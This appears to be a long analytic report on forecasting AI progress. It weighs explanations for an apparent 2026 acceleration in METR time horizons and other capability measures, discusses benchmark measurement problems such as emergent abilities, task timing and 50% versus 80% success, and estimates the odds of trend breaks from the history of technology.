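The AECI scores give some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 in February 2025 and o3 scored 149 two months later, which left Anthropic about nine points behind. According to dprkay, Anthropic's scores have since risen by about 29 points a year. The earlier rate was about 15, so a year at the new rate adds 14 extra points. If the gap was still open in October 2025, closing it would explain a bit more than half of that extra progress. METR lists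 an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The industry-wide figure of 1.4 also fits, since a company that is catching up would speed up more than the industry as a whole. But that figure is still above 1, so a late start at one company cannot explain all of the acceleration.

The acceleration may instead be mostly due to one large model. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its earlier top line, Opus. thezvi grants that the public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos with no change of slope, but says the unreleased models rule this out. When dprkay refitted the data with a step at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times when the new slope started ten weeks later to allow for delay. A jump may therefore account for part of METR's figure of 1.9.

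METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most familiar possible cause, does not explain the change at Anthropic. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than five times the compute of GPT-4, though the largest may have used more.

Compute probably mattered more at OpenAI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of OpenAI's break from trend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company had far more hardware than its earlier base models had used. It also had time for a few overlapping training runs of three or four months each in the five or six months before its latest base model. gw does not claim to know that this happened,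 but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

gw attributes OpenAI's break from trend to a compute overhang in pretraining, the oldest paradigm. If this is right, log-perplexity would fall quickly while pretraining catches up with the available hardware and accumulated ideas, and then more slowly. In that case, extending the new slope to 0.70 would be a mistake.

Finally, the break could be partly an artefact of measurement, as Toby Ord suspects. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it shifted when OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. A fairer unit is

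bits per byte = (L · N) / (B · log 2)

where L is the log-perplexity, N the number of tokens and B the number of bytes in the text. Suppose that the new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, and L rises by about 5% even if the model is no worse. GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old count, and some of the flat stretch would turn out to be hidden progress.

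That would make the break less sharp but would not remove it, because most of the steep fall came after the tokenizer changed. The small size of OpenAI's test text matters less than it might seem, because every model predicts the same text and its peculiarities affect all the scores in similar ways. Microsoft has also tested one of its own base models on the text with the same tokenizer, and thezvi reports a score of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that did not write the code in the test can therefore also get a low score. thezvi doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but does not rule it out.

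In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, in which mathematics counts for more among the strongest models. Reasoning training helps most with programming and agent tasks, so AECI may show a larger acceleration than a broader index would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks its systems can complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmarks suggest.

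### Data that could separate the explanations

Several of these causes were probably at work together, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Algorithms improve ever faster as AI does more of the work, first in the teams that use it most | Efficiency of algorithms by month and by team |
| Reasoning training came late to Anthropic | Its slope falls back to other companies' once it has caught up | Scores before and after reinforcement learning, for several companies |
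| One large model brought a jump | The old slope returns after a single step | Scores and training compute for Mythos and later models |
| Stored-up research and spare hardware | Log-perplexity falls fast for a few large runs, then slows | Training compute for all 13 base models, and the dates of the ideas behind them |
| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks on other texts | Bits per byte on larger and newer texts |

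Companies already hold most of this data. METR saw Anthropic's records on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the staff behind each advance, but could not publish them. Training compute would be the most useful single addition to OpenAI's chart. If log-perplexity has kept its old relation to compute, the break in OpenAI's trend came from more hardware and will last only as long as the company can keep expanding its training runs.

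None of these records would measure AI's contribution directly. To do that, a company would have to run an experiment, such as giving some research teams an older model for a few months and comparing their results with those of the other teams. This would set the company back in the race with its competitors, which may be why no company has announced such an experiment.

### Forecasts for 2026

The largest forecasting errors were about the pace of research. Greenblatt forecast a 1.15x to 1.3x speed-up, which means 17 to 20 points at the earlier rate of about 15 AECI points a year. Anthropic's models gained 29. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. They reasoned that good ideas get harder to find and progress depends on scaling up compute, so a large speed-up would need remarkable growth in some other input.

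The slowdown that some expected once RL compute caught up with pretraining compute has not come either. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written in 2025, suggested that this slowdown would keep the lead over the long-run trend below a year. Extending the previous section's mid-2024 forecast to November 2026 gives a time horizon of about six hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is 2.2 doublings higher, or about 15 months ahead, on a harder suite than the original.

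Ajeya Cotra erred in the other direction, with a forecast that was too low. In January she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. She raised that to more than 100 hours because METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least once. She warned that METR might not be able to measure a time horizon that long.

With a few weeks of the year left, the best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours. Her January forecast was close, but her revised forecast was almost four times too high, probably because the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 that prompted it was itself too high. Working back from 27 hours at a doubling every 3.6 months gives about five hours for Opus 4.6, which is at the bottom of METR's very wide interval. This comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and companies have stronger unreleased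 models, but it still shows the danger of abandoning a trend because of one noisy estimate.

### Whether faster research would bring a new paradigm sooner

If AI does speed up research, a new paradigm should also arrive sooner. In Alexander's formula, t/(t + T), each future year counts for m years of searching if research runs m times as fast from now on:

P = m·t / (m·t + T)

The table takes T as the nine years since the transformer.

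| Speed of research | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25% | 36% |
| 1.3x (top of Greenblatt's range) | 30% | 42% |
| 1.9x (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 39% | 51% |
| 3x (top of METR's range) | 50% | 63% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the search for a new paradigm speeds up as much as everything else, but several findings suggest that it speeds up less. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas researchers looking for a new paradigm have to choose a promising direction long before they can check it. AI is still weak at such judgements. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

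Most progress in pretraining may come from better data rather than new learning methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the publicly known methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The second figure is about 24% a year, close to Byrnes's estimate of 30% for core algorithms. The experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a leading model, so the proportions could differ at full scale. If they hold, AI that cleans and selects data would speed up the old paradigm without bringing a new one closer.

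Pachocki is more optimistic about new ideas. He has seen a single upgrade of the underlying model greatly increase the number of mathematical results, and he thinks pretraining research could see a similar surge as soon as 2027. Deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years, though he concedes that the field depends more on experiments than mathematics does. The advances he has in mind would still be pretraining, so they would steepen the trend of the existing paradigm. By Alexander's reasoning, that would give companies less reason to look for a successor.

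## Whether jumps lie in the AI systems or in the tests

A chart of AI ability can bend because the systems changed or because of how researchers score them. Toby Ord raised this doubt about OpenAI's log-perplexity record, but the best-known dispute over this question is several years older.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, forecasters cannot use a smooth trend to anticipate the next emergent ability.

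In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergence was a "mirage" that appears only under certain ways of scoring. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The chance of passing is

P = p¹⁰

When p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, P rises from 11% to 60%. The table shows a hypothetical series of models whose error rate halves from each row to the next.

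| Errors per step | Success on the ten-step task | Number of steps completed with probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 35% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 60% | 13.5 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 27 |

Scores on the ten-step test stay near zero, then surge, then level off, although the models improved steadily. The last column is much like a time horizon and roughly doubles from row to row.

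All-or-nothing scoring can still be appropriate, because many customers need all ten steps done correctly. If someone checks every attempt and reruns the system until one succeeds, they need 1/P attempts on average, where P is the chance that an attempt succeeds. That is about nine attempts when p, the success rate per step, is 0.8, and fewer than two when p is 0.95. A product can therefore go from nearly useless to cheap to use without a jump in the system's underlying skill. A forecaster could have predicted this change from p, but not from finished tasks alone.

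Some jumps do not depend on the scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The task is artificial, though, and does not show that the abilities people care about have such thresholds.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that finer scoring smooths some jumps but not others. When researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points, some runs may acquire an ability while others do not, with few in between. The average over many runs then rises gradually with scale, even though each run jumps. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so forecasters see something closer to a single run.

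### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all of its interactive environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Steady progress could have produced this rise. In the model behind the ECI, a score depends on ability C, difficulty D and a slope α, and solving for ability gives

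C − D = (1/α) · log(score / (1 − score))

Going from 1% to 70.3% takes 5.5/α points of ability, where α is the steepness of the test. The ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 10 points in eight months, so this trend would account for the jump only if α were about 0.55. On a test that steep, scores climb from 10% to 90% within about eight points, or six months of ordinary progress. If the test is less steep, ability on this kind of task must have risen faster than the general trend.

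The March score could not have shown whether the jump lay in the AI systems or in the test, because a model 10 points short of the test's difficulty and a model 30 points short would both have scored under 1%. Scores for the models released in between, or partial credit within each environment, would be more informative.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, about 30 points higher, when ARC Prize ran it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports a similar effect on ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another.

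A high score may also not carry over to ordinary use. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative.

### The units of a jump

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units, as the Celsius scale does. A benchmark can rank two models, but a small rise in its score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. Calling a new model a "big leap" therefore relies on a scale that nobody has justified.

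His objection also applies to the usual practice of measuring a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stands at 1, 2, 4 and 8 at four-month intervals and then reaches 32 at the next. A forecaster who extended the trend on a logarithmic scale would have expected 16, so the jump is one doubling, or four months of progress. A forecaster who extended the latest gain of 4 per period on a linear scale would have expected 12, and would call the same result a jump of 20 months.

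Lags between systems are safer to measure than the sizes of jumps. If one company's model reaches in June the score that another company's model reached in January, the lag is five months on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. The size of a jump is meaningful only if there is a good reason that the earlier trend was straight on the chosen scale. Steady doubling over many years is some evidence of that, though weaker evidence than a physical unit would provide.

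### Too few hard tasks

The time horizon avoids the problem of a single pass mark by using tasks of many lengths, but it needs some tasks that the best models fail. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

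METR later lowered the figure to 12 hours after correcting a statistical mistake. Alexander Barry described the correction in a note for METR (2026) and tested other choices the researchers could reasonably have made. The suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

In one test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which it had not really done, and its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. At the top of the scale, mistakes on very easy tasks can therefore raise a model's time horizon.

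Barry also left out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR had made public. Most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to about 7 hours. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects the drop shows only how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

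METR has since added harder tasks, but the problem will return, because timing people gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, and this cost doubles whenever the time horizon doubles. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

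### The people who set the scale

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He mainly criticizes its figures for how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited its engineers mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and for the original paper it used 286 successful attempts on 97 of the longer tasks, or about three per task. It also paid by the hour, so slower workers earned more. Witkin mentions that METR added bonuses for speed but does not think they solve the problem.

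These faults could make every time horizon wrong and still leave the trend intact. Suppose that the measured time for a task is

measured time = c · tᵏ

where t is the time that a properly chosen sample of people would need. If everyone was slow by the same factor, c changes and k stays at 1. The whole line moves up or down, and the doubling time stays the same. If the error grows with the length of the task, k differs from 1, and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by k. A k of 1.1 turns a true doubling time of 4 months into 3.6. Between a one-minute task and a 30-hour task, that means an extra error of about 2.1x, so even a large error at one end of the scale changes the long-run trend by only about a tenth.

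The recent trend is less certain because it depends on the longest tasks, and METR has only estimated times for most of those. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which METR's published data cannot confirm or rule out. If so, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, k would be below 1, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, so some of the errors understate AI's ability.

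Witkin also complains that about a third of the tasks taken from METR's largest collection may have public solutions, which models could have memorised. Barry's comparison is somewhat reassuring, since most models did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones. But METR counted fewer public tasks than Witkin did, so Barry's comparison may have missed some.

### Half the time or four times in five

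A 50% success rate is easy to estimate but a poor guide to practical usefulness. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar. When people worried in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly every task, he replied that the tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, largely agrees about the measure's practical limits. In a 2026 note for METR, he writes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over.

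METR obtains the 80% figure from the same curve as the 50% figure:

80% time horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% time horizon h when β is 1, and a tenth when β is 0.6. Because the curve has only two parameters, better results on very hard tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% time horizon. The apparent slowdown in the 80% time horizon since o3, which readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed, may be partly due to this.

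Researchers disagree on whether METR's 80% time horizons for recent models are too high or too low. Barry found that other reasonable curves raise them by up to 100%, while *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concludes that they are about ten times too high. By its account, METR's figure describes tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. A random mixture also includes unusually hard tasks, so the tasks have to be much shorter for 80% of attempts to succeed.

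The same reanalysis finds that four growth curves fit METR's data equally well. A straight line on the logarithmic scale predicts a 125-year time horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, and a curve that bends upwards predicts one between mid-2028 and early 2032.

There is no figure for 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to produce one, and that errors in the tasks would have to be far rarer than 1%.

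### Tasks that a computer cannot score

METR and most other benchmark developers score their tasks automatically. Kwa explains that this tends to overstate models' real ability, because any task a computer can grade can also serve as an RL environment. To avoid this, a test has to be more realistic than the environments companies train on, which is hard for a much smaller organisation to achieve.

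METR's *Notes* include a direct check from March 2026. Maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the changes by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Witkin cites a similar result from METR's original paper, which rated its tasks for "messiness", or how closely they resemble untidy real work. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

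Outside programming, the differences are larger. Kwa reports that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making real coffee was about two minutes.

The judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 included designing evaluations and rating philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at rating the arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

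These tasks are probably closer than programming puzzles to the work of finding a new paradigm. But a result of zero useful designs, like the March scores on ARC-AGI-3, does not show whether a model is nearly good enough or far from it. METR's researchers also set their own standard of usefulness, and a single round of results cannot show a trend.

### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark forecasts with Google's and OpenAI's own records of how AI performs at research tasks. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

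Part of the 33x gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while experts in a field may work up to ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, a gap of about 3x to 4x remains. A constant gap would do little harm to a forecast, because even 33x is only five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing.

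OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data to test that. The company's agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a rough time horizon for real work.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
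|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The time horizon on METR's benchmark doubles about every 3.6 months. At 50% success, performance on real work at OpenAI improved somewhat more slowly than that, and the gap widened by nearly half in seven months. At 80% success, performance on real work hardly improved, which fits Naam's account. However, the 80% row is much less reliable because its figures come from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

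OpenAI warns that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. If monitoring grew from a quarter of these tasks to half, and coding made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 39% to 52% with no improvement in the models. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide real gains. Usage data is more realistic than a benchmark, but the tasks change from month to month.

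The two kinds of evidence also lead to different descriptions of the same systems. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents still failed at nearly two-thirds of tasks of four to eight hours. Both statements can be true of a system that sometimes completes tasks of several days. Similarly, the best model on ShellBench had three identical attempts at each everyday task and passed all three on fewer than half of the tasks.

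### Carrying a measure over to a new paradigm

A measure stays useful across training paradigms only if it records what a system achieves. Log-perplexity did not capture the gains from reasoning training, and it would have no clear meaning for a system that learned from video. METR could put pretrained models and reasoning models on one trend line because it measured tasks by the time a person needs for them, which does not depend on how an AI system learned to do them.

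Benchmark scores also have to keep roughly the same relation to useful work. Reasoning training made this harder, because it gives models practice on checkable tasks, which make up most of the benchmarks. If scores exaggerate usefulness by a fixed amount, a forecaster can correct for it by discounting every score. But if a new paradigm increased the exaggeration, scores would rise faster than usefulness. If models in a new paradigm learned mainly from real work, benchmark scores could understate their usefulness, especially if they kept learning after release.

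To check whether a jump lies in the AI systems or in the test, researchers could give old and new systems the same benchmark and the same sample of real work while both are available. If old and new systems with equal benchmark scores do the work equally well, the old trend is still a fair baseline. Otherwise, the trend has to start again with the new systems.

METR's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes, could help with the comparison. It is the budget at which an AI system and people achieve the same improvement. It counts the cost of computation and labour, so it works for any kind of system, and it gives credit for partial gains instead of setting a pass mark. METR's early estimates, from its NanoGPT experiment, range from $0 to $3,300. But it only works for measurable improvements, so it leaves out the choice of research direction. No measure of that choice yet has a long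 enough record to extrapolate.

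## How often trends break, and how to forecast with that risk

Even a good measure of AI capability can break from its trend, so anyone who extrapolates from it needs some idea of how likely that is. Researchers have estimated the odds from the history of other technologies and of AI itself.

### Jumps in other technologies

The best-known search for jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The researchers listed inventions that they or others suspected of having caused a sudden leap, such as the cotton gin. For each one, they chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and collected historical data. This gave them 38 trends from 21 case studies.

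To size a jump, they compared each new data point with the value that earlier progress implied:

size in years = (new value − last value) / yearly progress − years elapsed

In their example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention has now taken it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is worth 95 years of progress. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if, in their judgement, it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

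*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused a large, robust jump in at least one trend. Five more caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from the researchers' best guess of the trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to be remarkable. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year.

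Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest breaks in a trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists several possible causes. Fission was a new physical phenomenon, and by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so a chart of cost might have shown no jump.

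The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to compete on that route. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which liners reached around 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of them. The sudden jump in transatlantic speed therefore reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes.

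Somebody who followed both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump. Grace argues that the jump in weapon delivery speed from intercontinental missiles was also predictable, because an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent, and rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes. The equivalent in AI would be to track a new training method's progress separately while it still performs worse than language models.

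The discovery of high-temperature superconductors brought a sudden jump and then faster progress. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a ceramic raised the record above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace counts 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

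### Correcting for the choice of cases

AI Impacts treats its 32% as a loose upper bound for technology in general because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies.

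Sempere then assumed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for large, robust ones. That leaves 4 in 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounds to 10%. The one-third is a guess, weakly supported by the AI Impacts study, which had found large, robust jumps in three of the eight technologies that also appear in his list. He suspects that the strict test excludes real jumps for which the data are poor, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

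He also estimated that technologies took 13 to 163 years to have their first big jump, with an average of 88, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. That suggests about a 1% chance a year for a technology that has such a jump at some point. If only 10% of technologies do, the chance for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year. AI Impacts' average is the same, though this is partly luck, because its average includes long stretches of ancient and medieval history with sparse data.

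### Whether AI belongs in this class

Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance that it ever has a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, or 0.6% a year overall. He did this partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models. He says he did not make the adjustment in a principled way.

AI Impacts' own AI cases suggest the opposite. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years or more ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, and the largest deviation Grace mentions was four years. The image-recognition network AlexNet was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old.

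AI also lacks some conditions that accompanied jumps elsewhere. All ten trends whose shape kept switching between linear and exponential had jumps, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. AI capability trends have been fairly consistent, apart from changes of slope. Trends in particular product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. AI companies, by contrast, spend heavily on improving overall performance.

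A learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would look more like the nuclear case. Researchers would understand it only after the hardware to exploit it existed, and it would rest on a principle that earlier systems did not use. It might also resemble the aeroplane, improving for years before it could compete with existing systems. These parallels make a jump conceivable but do not give its probability.

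A bigger difficulty is that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI progresses very fast. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, ten years of progress on the time horizon is 33 doublings, or a factor of about ten billion. That would take the time horizon from 27 hours to more than 30 million years. Hardly any event in AI could count as a jump by this measure.

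The rise from twice the power of TNT to 4,500 times its power is about 11 doublings. On the time-horizon trend, that would be a little over three years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to list as even a moderate jump. The low historical rate is therefore evidence about jumps worth a century of progress, but AI forecasters mostly worry about jumps worth one to three years, which may be far more common.

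### AI's own record

Counting breaks within AI avoids the problem of units but leaves very few cases. Greenblatt's two possible massive breaks in about 20 years, deep learning and generative pretraining, do not include reasoning training. In the Redwood Research essay on RL environments, he writes that it probably brought only somewhat above-trend progress in 2025. If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate λ, the chance of at least one within t years is

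P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Greenblatt suggests a rate of about one every 10 years and is sympathetic to one every 20 or one every 7.

| Average rate | Chance within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| One every 10 years | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| One every 7 years | 13% | 35% | 51% |

The 26% is close to the 25% that Alexander's Lindy calculation gives for another advance as important as the transformer. But both estimates are based on a handful of events, and they are not independent, because GPT-1 was an application of the transformer.

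The range in the table is narrower than the evidence justifies. If breaks occur at random, two in 20 years are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any average rate from about one every 83 years to about one every 3 years. The chance of a break within three years could therefore be as low as 4% or as high as 66%. The count also depends on what qualifies as a break. Greenblatt includes AlexNet because of what it started, but AI Impacts found no large jump in the image-recognition scores themselves.

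Greenblatt cites the rate as one reason he doesn't put a very low probability on AI fully automating AI research within a few years, though he adds that even a massive breakthrough might not be enough. The chance of a massive break is lower than the chance of a new paradigm, since reasoning training was a new paradigm by this report's definition but added nothing to his count.

### A forecast with a chance of a jump

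A forecaster can combine a trend with these odds in a few lines of arithmetic. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, and it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues for a year, the time horizon will be

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 272 hours

or about seven weeks of full-time work. A jump worth one extra year of progress multiplies this by ten again, to about 2,740 hours, or 16 months of work.

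Give the jump a 10% chance, which is what one break a decade implies for a single year. The mean forecast rises from 272 hours to

0.9 × 272 + 0.1 × 2,740 ≈ 520 hours

The median is still 272 hours, because there is a 90% chance of no jump.

Real outcomes would also scatter around the trend. Suppose that they do so with a standard deviation of one doubling, which is about how far the old trend line missed GPT-5. The chance that the time horizon ends up below a given length is then

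F = 0.9 · Φ(d) + 0.1 · Φ(d − 3.33)

where d is the number of doublings between 272 hours and that length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 3.33 is the size of the jump in doublings.

| Forecast for one year ahead | Trend only | With a 10% chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 272 hours | 300 hours |
| Mean | 346 hours | 660 hours |
| 90th percentile | 660 hours | 1,240 hours |
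| 95th percentile | 850 hours | 2,760 hours |
| Chance of more than 1,000 hours | 3% | 12% |

The median moves by about half a month's progress, but the mean nearly doubles, the 95th percentile more than triples, and a time horizon of over 1,000 hours becomes four times as likely. Two forecasters who agree on the most likely path can therefore disagree completely about how much to prepare for extreme outcomes.

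The mean is a poor summary of such a forecast because it depends mostly on the assumed size of the jump. If the jump is worth two years instead of one, the mean rises from 660 hours to about 3,800, while the median stays at 300. Percentiles, or the chance of passing a particular threshold, are more informative.

Progress could also stall. Adding a 10% chance that the time horizon stays around 27 hours, and reducing the chance of ordinary progress to 80%, returns the median to 272 hours, because the stall and the jump balance each other on a logarithmic scale. The mean falls only to about 630 hours, because a stall lowers the central forecast by at most 245 hours, while a jump raises it by nearly 2,500.

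### The effect of the slope

Changing the doubling time has a much larger effect on the median. The table repeats the calculation for two slower rates that METR has measured and one hypothetical faster rate. The jump always equals one year of progress at the given rate.

| Doubling time | Median after 1 year, trend only | With a 10% chance of a jump | Median after 2 years, trend only |
|---|---|---|---|
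| 7 months (long-run trend) | 89 hours | 97 hours | 290 hours |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 187 hours | 206 hours | 1,290 hours |
| 3.6 months (latest estimate) | 272 hours | 300 hours | 2,740 hours |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 432 hours | 476 hours | 6,900 hours |

The chance of a jump raises each median forecast by about a tenth. For the one-year forecast, shortening the doubling time from 3.6 months to 3 raises the median by more than half, and returning to the long-run trend cuts it by two-thirds. The latest rate gives a time horizon about three times as long as the long-run rate does after one year, and more than nine times as long after two.

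For forecasts of a year or two, then, it is more useful to work out the current slope than to refine the odds of a breakthrough. Over longer periods, the chance that a break has already happened passes 50%, and the median forecast then includes one. This takes about seven years if breaks come once every 10 years on average, and about five if they come once every 7. A straight line to 2035 is therefore a much weaker baseline than a straight line to 2028, even if nothing in the data suggests a break today.

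Treating the jump and the slope as separate is a simplification, because a jump would probably come with a steeper slope if Grace's observation about growth rates applies to AI. If a jump halfway through the year also halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, the time horizon at the end of the year would be about 8,700 hours instead of 2,740. The median would barely change here either, since only the 10% of cases with a jump are affected.

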